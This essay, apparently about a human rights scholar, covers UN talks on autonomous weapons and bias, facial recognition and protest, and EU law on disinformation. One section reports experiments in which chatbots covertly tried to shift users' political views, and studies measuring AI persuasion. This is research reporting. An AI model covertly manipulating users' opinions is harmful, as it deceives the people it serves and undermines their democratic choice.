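The better argument for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people is that outsiders may never be able to check which traits the software relies on. This argument applies to software that has learned its own patterns from data, but it is much weaker against a gun that returns fire at a muzzle flash, since anyone can see what triggers it. The ICRC (2026) nevertheless wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. This rule is easier to verify than one that depends on inspecting software,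 but it would also forbid weapons to which the argument from bias hardly applies.

### How states split over naming gender and race

States have been arguing about how to describe bias in the UN text since at least 2021, when a draft listed "social biases, including gender and racial bias" as a key consideration. Some states welcomed the phrase, but others opposed it, partly arguing that researchers still had to establish whether AI systems are biased at all. Chandler found this surprising, given how much evidence of bias there was from civilian systems. The opponents' argument would have been stronger if they had limited it to weapons, on which Chandler agrees there is less research.

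The dispute returned in May 2023, when the Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias and Canada wanted the text to mention ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Mexico wanted states to commit to preventing bias, not just mitigating it. The report adopted that month referred only to reducing "unintended bias". In March 2024 Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay submitted a working paper called "Addressing bias in autonomous weapons", which SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, cites in a paper on military AI.

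They got part of what they wanted. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any CCW member can join, does the drafting. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of that December, states "should" do what they can to prevent as well as mitigate "unintended bias", and the clause also covers bias that comes from the data. It includes Mexico's verb, "prevent", but doesn't mention gender or race.

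The word "unintended" excludes the commander in the invented town, who chose his rule on purpose. He would still violate other parts of the draft, which prohibit attacks on civilians and require distinction. The clause on bias matters more in milder cases, such as software that is accurate on average but makes three times as many mistakes about one ethnic group. If the text named gender and race, testers would know which groups to compare. Without those words, a government could report a good average and say it had complied.

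The clause on bias seems to have stayed in the draft for most of 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September session, Armenia welcomes the safeguards on bias in a revised draft circulated the day before the group finished. The list of deletions that Human Rights Watch (2026) published after the session does not include bias.

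### Ireland and the United Kingdom

Ireland, one of the nine sponsors of the paper on bias, also has a national campaign for a treaty. In a poll, 81% of Irish respondents backed work towards one, and the Irish parliament held a hearing on the subject in April 2026. Agreeing with a pollster takes little commitment, so the poll is not evidence that Irish voters would give the issue much weight in an election.

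Belfast, where Schippers taught for years, is near the Irish border but comes under the United Kingdom's defence policy. The British government did not sponsor the 2024 paper, and it is more cautious about a treaty than Austria, Ireland's co-sponsor. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records both countries' positions. Britain praised the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could command broad support and preserve the consensus. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate, and warned that another round of deliberation would not resolve anything. Because the CCW works by consensus, any new mandate has to be acceptable to even the least willing government.

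Schippers's Strathclyde profile mentions no role in Stop Killer Robots or the Irish campaign, and it lists the ethics of autonomous weapons as previous research. Her documented contribution to the public debate is her writing, chiefly the two articles of 2018. She shared some of the campaigners' worries in those articles, but that is not evidence that she joined the campaigners.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

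Supporters of a treaty had already failed once because the CCW decides by consensus. Its five-yearly review conference ended without progress in 2021 because Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021). Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly in New York, which decides by vote. On 22 December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). In 2025 it asked the CCW to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025), in a resolution backed by 156 states. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, however, so these votes showed the majority's position without obliging the minority to follow it.

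The experts met formally in Geneva for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Laura Varella, who coordinates WILPF's disarmament work, followed the March 2026 session and reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose that week from over 40 to over 70. The United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The difference is considerable, since an officer may judge carefully and in good faith that it is safe to release a weapon over a valley, and then have no control over it because he cannot call it back.

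The group agreed its final report in September. According to Human Rights Watch, the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, so the American wording did not prevail. But Russia, the United States and others secured deep cuts elsewhere, removing the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability and the mention of ethical considerations. The text now covers only the laws of war, whereas earlier versions referred to international law in general. That leaves out human rights law, which is Schippers's field and would govern a police force's use of an autonomous weapon.

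The report did bring some progress on one of the two disputes Schippers identified in 2018, over what "autonomy" means in a weapon. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed on a definition. The draft of December 2025 defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of the target, so a government could not use that human input to avoid the definition. But the draft left open the possibility of excluding certain types of system, which states can use to protect weapons they already own.

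The review conference in November 2026 took up her other dispute, over when anyone may legitimately use such weapons. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's voting members, a majority. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

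On 20 November the conference extended the experts' work on a text until 2028 without agreeing to open negotiations on a new protocol. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), reports that the conference left it to the experts to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The experts also decide by consensus, so any government that opposes a treaty can block the recommendation. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. No government could veto this, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out, given their present positions.

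## Facial recognition, democracy and AI regulation, 2019–2026

Schippers turned to civilian uses of AI while she was still writing about weapons. In August 2019, the year before her handbook chapter on autonomous weapons came out, she published *Facial recognition* (2019) in The Conversation. The article gives ten reasons to worry about the use of this technology in public places.

A police watchlist for facial recognition resembles an autonomous weapon's target profile in that people decide beforehand whom the software should pick out of a crowd, although a match leads to a police stop instead of a strike. Schippers connected weapons with surveillance in 2018, when she wrote about Project Maven. In 2019 she used a phrase from the weapons debate, asking that trained operators "exercise meaningful control" over what happens after a match.

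### Ten reasons to worry

Facial recognition is a biometric technology, which identifies or classifies people by bodily traits. The software compares a face on camera with a database of faces. In six of her ten reasons, Schippers essentially objects that this gives the authorities a new power with hardly any limits. Somebody has to search ordinary CCTV footage for a particular person, whereas facial recognition can follow everyone automatically. Most countries had no specific law on it in 2019. The people on camera had not consented and could not know whether police forces and companies were sharing their pictures to build watchlists. She concluded that the technology violates privacy and the principle that surveillance must be necessary and proportionate.

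That conclusion fits some uses of facial recognition better than others. Schippers wanted surveillance restricted to the pursuit of serious crime. Police who use cameras on a van to find a dozen people wanted for violent offences, and immediately delete every other face, might meet her standard, while a network that logs everybody's movements would not. She ended by asking for "proper regulation", as she had for AI in general the year before, and did not call for a ban.

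Three more reasons concern error and discrimination. The software is worse at recognising people of colour, especially women, as Chandler also pointed out. Operators may trust it too much (automation bias). Police can also use it selectively on migrants and minorities.

These complaints are in tension with the first six. A state can follow everyone only if the software recognises people correctly, so fixing the errors also makes blanket surveillance more effective. Schippers clearly would not welcome more accurate software, so she must object to more than the errors.

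### Why a camera can keep people away from a protest

Her remaining reason is that surveillance can deter people from protesting, which she calls a "chilling effect". Suppose a nurse is thinking of joining a march of 10,000 people against the government's health policy. She would normally be practically anonymous in the crowd, because officers would need months to put names to all the faces. With facial recognition and a large enough database, they could have most of the names by evening. She doesn't know how long the police will keep the list or whether her employer will see it. Her presence adds very little to so large a march, so even a small risk may keep her at home. If a fifth of the marchers reason as she does, 2,000 stay away.

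This can happen even if nobody misuses the list, because the nurse only has to believe that somebody might. Greater accuracy makes that belief more reasonable. The people who march anyway are also worse off, because their protest is smaller. Schippers's profile at the University of Strathclyde describes an interest in the "collective exercise of political rights".

Schippers gave no figures for how many people facial recognition keeps away from protests, and such figures would be hard to collect. Many protesters post pictures of their own faces from the march, so the deterrent effect is probably weak for people who feel safe and much stronger for people whose immigration status is uncertain.

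### Error and bias since 2019

Her claim about accuracy describes the software of 2019 and may not hold for current systems. Recent evidence better supports her broader claim that the harm is unequal. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of the British Parliament, drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings for its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee found the risks of AI particularly acute for groups such as Black and minority ethnic people, and its concerns included the scanning of faces in public without consent. This judgement covers many kinds of AI, however, and does not measure how often current facial recognition systems misidentify Black women.

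Better accuracy would not remove the inequality, because police would still scan people in some neighbourhoods more often than in others. A witness quoted by Computer Weekly in November 2025 said that "debiasing" police data was "simply not good enough". Heavy policing of an area produces more records of trouble there, which then seem to justify more policing. In a hypothetical example, a camera wrongly matches one passer-by in 1,000, whatever their race. Police who scan 10,000 people every week in one neighbourhood would get 520 false matches a year, while police who scan 10,000 people once a year in another would get ten.

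The committee also shares Schippers's concern about automation bias. It does not accept the "mere presence" of a human in the process as meaningful involvement (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

### Cambridge Analytica and the targeting of voters

On 2 October 2019, six weeks after the facial recognition article, Schippers spoke on AI and democratic governance to a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) in Strasbourg. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The motion behind the inquiry, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2019), listed personalised political targeting among the ways AI was already influencing democracy. At the meeting, the Italian rapporteur, Deborah Bergamini, called for national and international rules, according to PACE's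 *AI will be a determining factor for the future of humanity* (2019). A year later the Assembly called for an international convention on AI, as Agence Europe reported in *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*, though Schippers's address alone is unlikely to have led to this.

*Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Politics* (Schippers 2020) also begins with targeting. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign hired Cambridge Analytica, a company that harvested data from more than 50 million Facebook users without their knowledge. An algorithm analysed the profiles for personality traits and likely voting intentions. The company used the results to find swing voters and send them messages that critics described as deliberate misinformation.

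The article, in the magazine *Political Insight*, also discussed an altered video that made Nancy Pelosi, then the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, sound drunk. It is an odd example of the dangers of AI, because slowing down a recording is enough to make someone's speech sound slurred.

The article is about whether democracy can survive in the age of AI. Schippers returned to the question in a November 2023 public talk called "Can democracy survive AI?" In her 2025 chapter on disinformation, discussed below, she answers that law can protect democratic debate if it binds the technology companies, but she is unsure whether European law can withstand their power.

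### How well does AI manipulate people?

The Cambridge Analytica story is frightening largely because it suggests that a company can change people's votes without their noticing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly influence people. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

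| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert method had very little effect. The open conversation worked, but outside an experiment people have to agree to have it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since they assign people to conversations they might never have chosen.

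The experiment tested chatbots, not targeted advertising. The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, whereas an advertiser can show a voter a message at any time. The chatbot also argued against whatever each participant believed, while Cambridge Analytica looked for people who were already wavering. And a campaign may want to keep its opponent's supporters from voting, which doesn't require changing anyone's opinion.

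Argyle and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to voter targeting. AI-written messages changed people's attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that tailoring a message to its reader worked much better than sending everyone the same one. If that holds for real campaigns, personal data does little to make messages more persuasive, although it can still help a campaign decide whom to contact.

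In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a British government study in which AI models moved opinions about five points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but he finds no sign of comparable effects outside the laboratory. The current evidence therefore supports a limited worry about people who willingly discuss politics with a persuasive machine more than it supports the fear of hidden mass manipulation.

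### Disinformation and the limits of human rights law

In an open-access chapter of *Online Disinformation, Microtargeting, and Freedom of Expression*, Schippers (2025) concedes that nobody has shown that disinformation (falsehoods spread deliberately to deceive) or targeting significantly affects election results. She thinks disinformation harms democracy anyway, and that human rights law is badly suited to dealing with it.

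One obstacle is Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Since 1976 the European Court of Human Rights has held that this includes ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Political speech gets the strongest protection. A government that restricts it must have a basis in law and show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The Court had not yet ruled on disinformation when Schippers wrote, but she infers that Article 10 may well protect much of it.

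Another obstacle is the kind of harm involved. Suppose a party tells pensioners in one district that its rival will close their hospital, and shows the advertisement to nobody else. The rival can't answer a claim it hasn't seen, and a student next door to one of the pensioners votes without knowing what her neighbour was told. Schippers draws on the legal scholar Judit Bayer, who thinks targeting also wrongs the people it leaves out, because it denies them information. She also quotes Jonathan Zittrain, who calls the manipulation of voters by platforms a wrong "to everyone, even non-users".

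The student could probably do little about it in court. The European Court hears complaints from people who say a state has violated their own rights, but here a party and an advertising company acted, and no state did anything to her. Her personal loss is also tiny, even if the loss to the public is large.

Bayer's claim goes too far if it means that every undelivered advertisement violates somebody's rights. Parties have always told farmers one thing and trade unionists another, but a reporter could attend a union meeting and record what the candidate said. Reporters can't observe an advertisement on a pensioner's phone in the same way. A public register of political advertisements would do much to solve that problem without forbidding anyone to speak.

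### What European law does instead

Schippers argues that the protection of human rights has moved into other branches of law, especially EU regulations, which can bind companies directly. She welcomes this but finds gaps in each of the four she examines.

| EU law | What it offers | The gap she finds |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Restricts the use of sensitive data such as political opinions | Exemptions, for example for data people have made public themselves |
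| Digital Services Act | Makes the largest platforms answer for risks to elections and public debate | Mentions disinformation only in recitals, which are not binding |
| AI Act | Requires disclosure of deepfakes | Says little about targeted disinformation |
| Regulation on political advertising | Requires transparency, and explicit consent to targeting with personal data | Leaves out much private messaging, for example on WhatsApp |

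The regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, comes closest to what Schippers wants. It governs how advertisers choose their audience but not what their ads say. This makes it easier to reconcile with Article 10, because a party that may not select voters by their inferred religion can still send everyone the same message. But she doubts that a consent rule will stop a foreign state that ignores the law.

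An experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives some support to transparency rules. Telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect by 6.83 points, and the effect fell on all 60 policies tested. A label that says only "advertisement" might reduce it less.

According to the University of Turku's *The Book ‘Political Disinformation and the Law’*, relying on platforms lets companies decide what counts as disinformation, a job that normally belongs to judges, and Europe has no clear definition for them to apply. Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025), in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, add that it is hard to prove what harm online influence has caused, and want any state action against it to be lawful and strictly proportionate. That requirement is a problem for Schippers,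 who herself calls the harms "empirically unproven", because a government can't easily show that a restriction on speech is proportionate to a harm nobody has measured. Her case is therefore much stronger for rules on targeting and disclosure than for removing false statements, and she is wary of broad content regulation for similar reasons.

She also recommends teaching people of all ages to judge what they read online, together with a wider political education. She says foreign interference will need new regulatory tools, but does not design them.

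*The European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, a ten-page report by Schippers, Ferreira and Veiga (2024), assesses the Act's provisions on fundamental rights, identifies gaps and recommends improvements. In her 2025 chapter, Schippers sees a substantial gap between the Act's commitments to human rights and the exemptions in its binding rules. Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, must assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, but many other private users do not have to. The Act also forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes.

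### Utility or futility?

On 19 October 2026, Schippers gave a talk called "The (f)utility of a human rights-based approach to AI regulation". Her University of Strathclyde profile lists only the title and date, so the 2025 chapter is the best guide to her doubts. She has not given up on human rights. Holyrood's *Human rights at risk in AI revolution, experts warn* reports that she told a Scottish conference on digital policing that the debate should focus on human rights, not just ethics, and should look beyond privacy to rights such as freedom of assembly. She also feared that states might weaken an international agreement until it achieved little.

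The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defends human rights as a moral compass for governing AI, against critics who find them too Western, too individualistic, too narrow or too abstract. A legal objection is that human rights bind only states. In the Council of Europe's *Regulation is crucial for responsible AI*, Michael O'Flaherty, the Council's human rights commissioner, accepts that they were designed to hold states to account, but says that they must now govern private power as well. The Convention already provides a way to do this because it obliges states to protect people's rights as well as respect them, so a government that lets companies violate those rights may itself be at fault.

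The best defence of the rights-based approach is that courts are only one means of enforcing it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to pass an AI Bill that bans the most dangerous uses, imposes duties on companies throughout the supply chain, including those that design the systems, and sets up a regulator with strong sanctions. Such a regulator could act without waiting for a victim. It could demand to see the advertisement about the hospital even though the student next door has hardly any claim of her own, and it could act against cameras at a march on behalf of people who never went. Human rights would justify its rules and also limit them, since Article 10 would prevent it from becoming a censor.

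Schippers's chapter is compatible with this defence. She argues that human rights law is not enough on its own, and the laws she examines exist partly to protect human rights. Even an individual's claim against a state, the part of human rights law that looks weakest against disinformation, can work well against police cameras, because the state is doing the surveillance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face the police had probably scanned while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. It held that South Wales Police had violated his right to privacy because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
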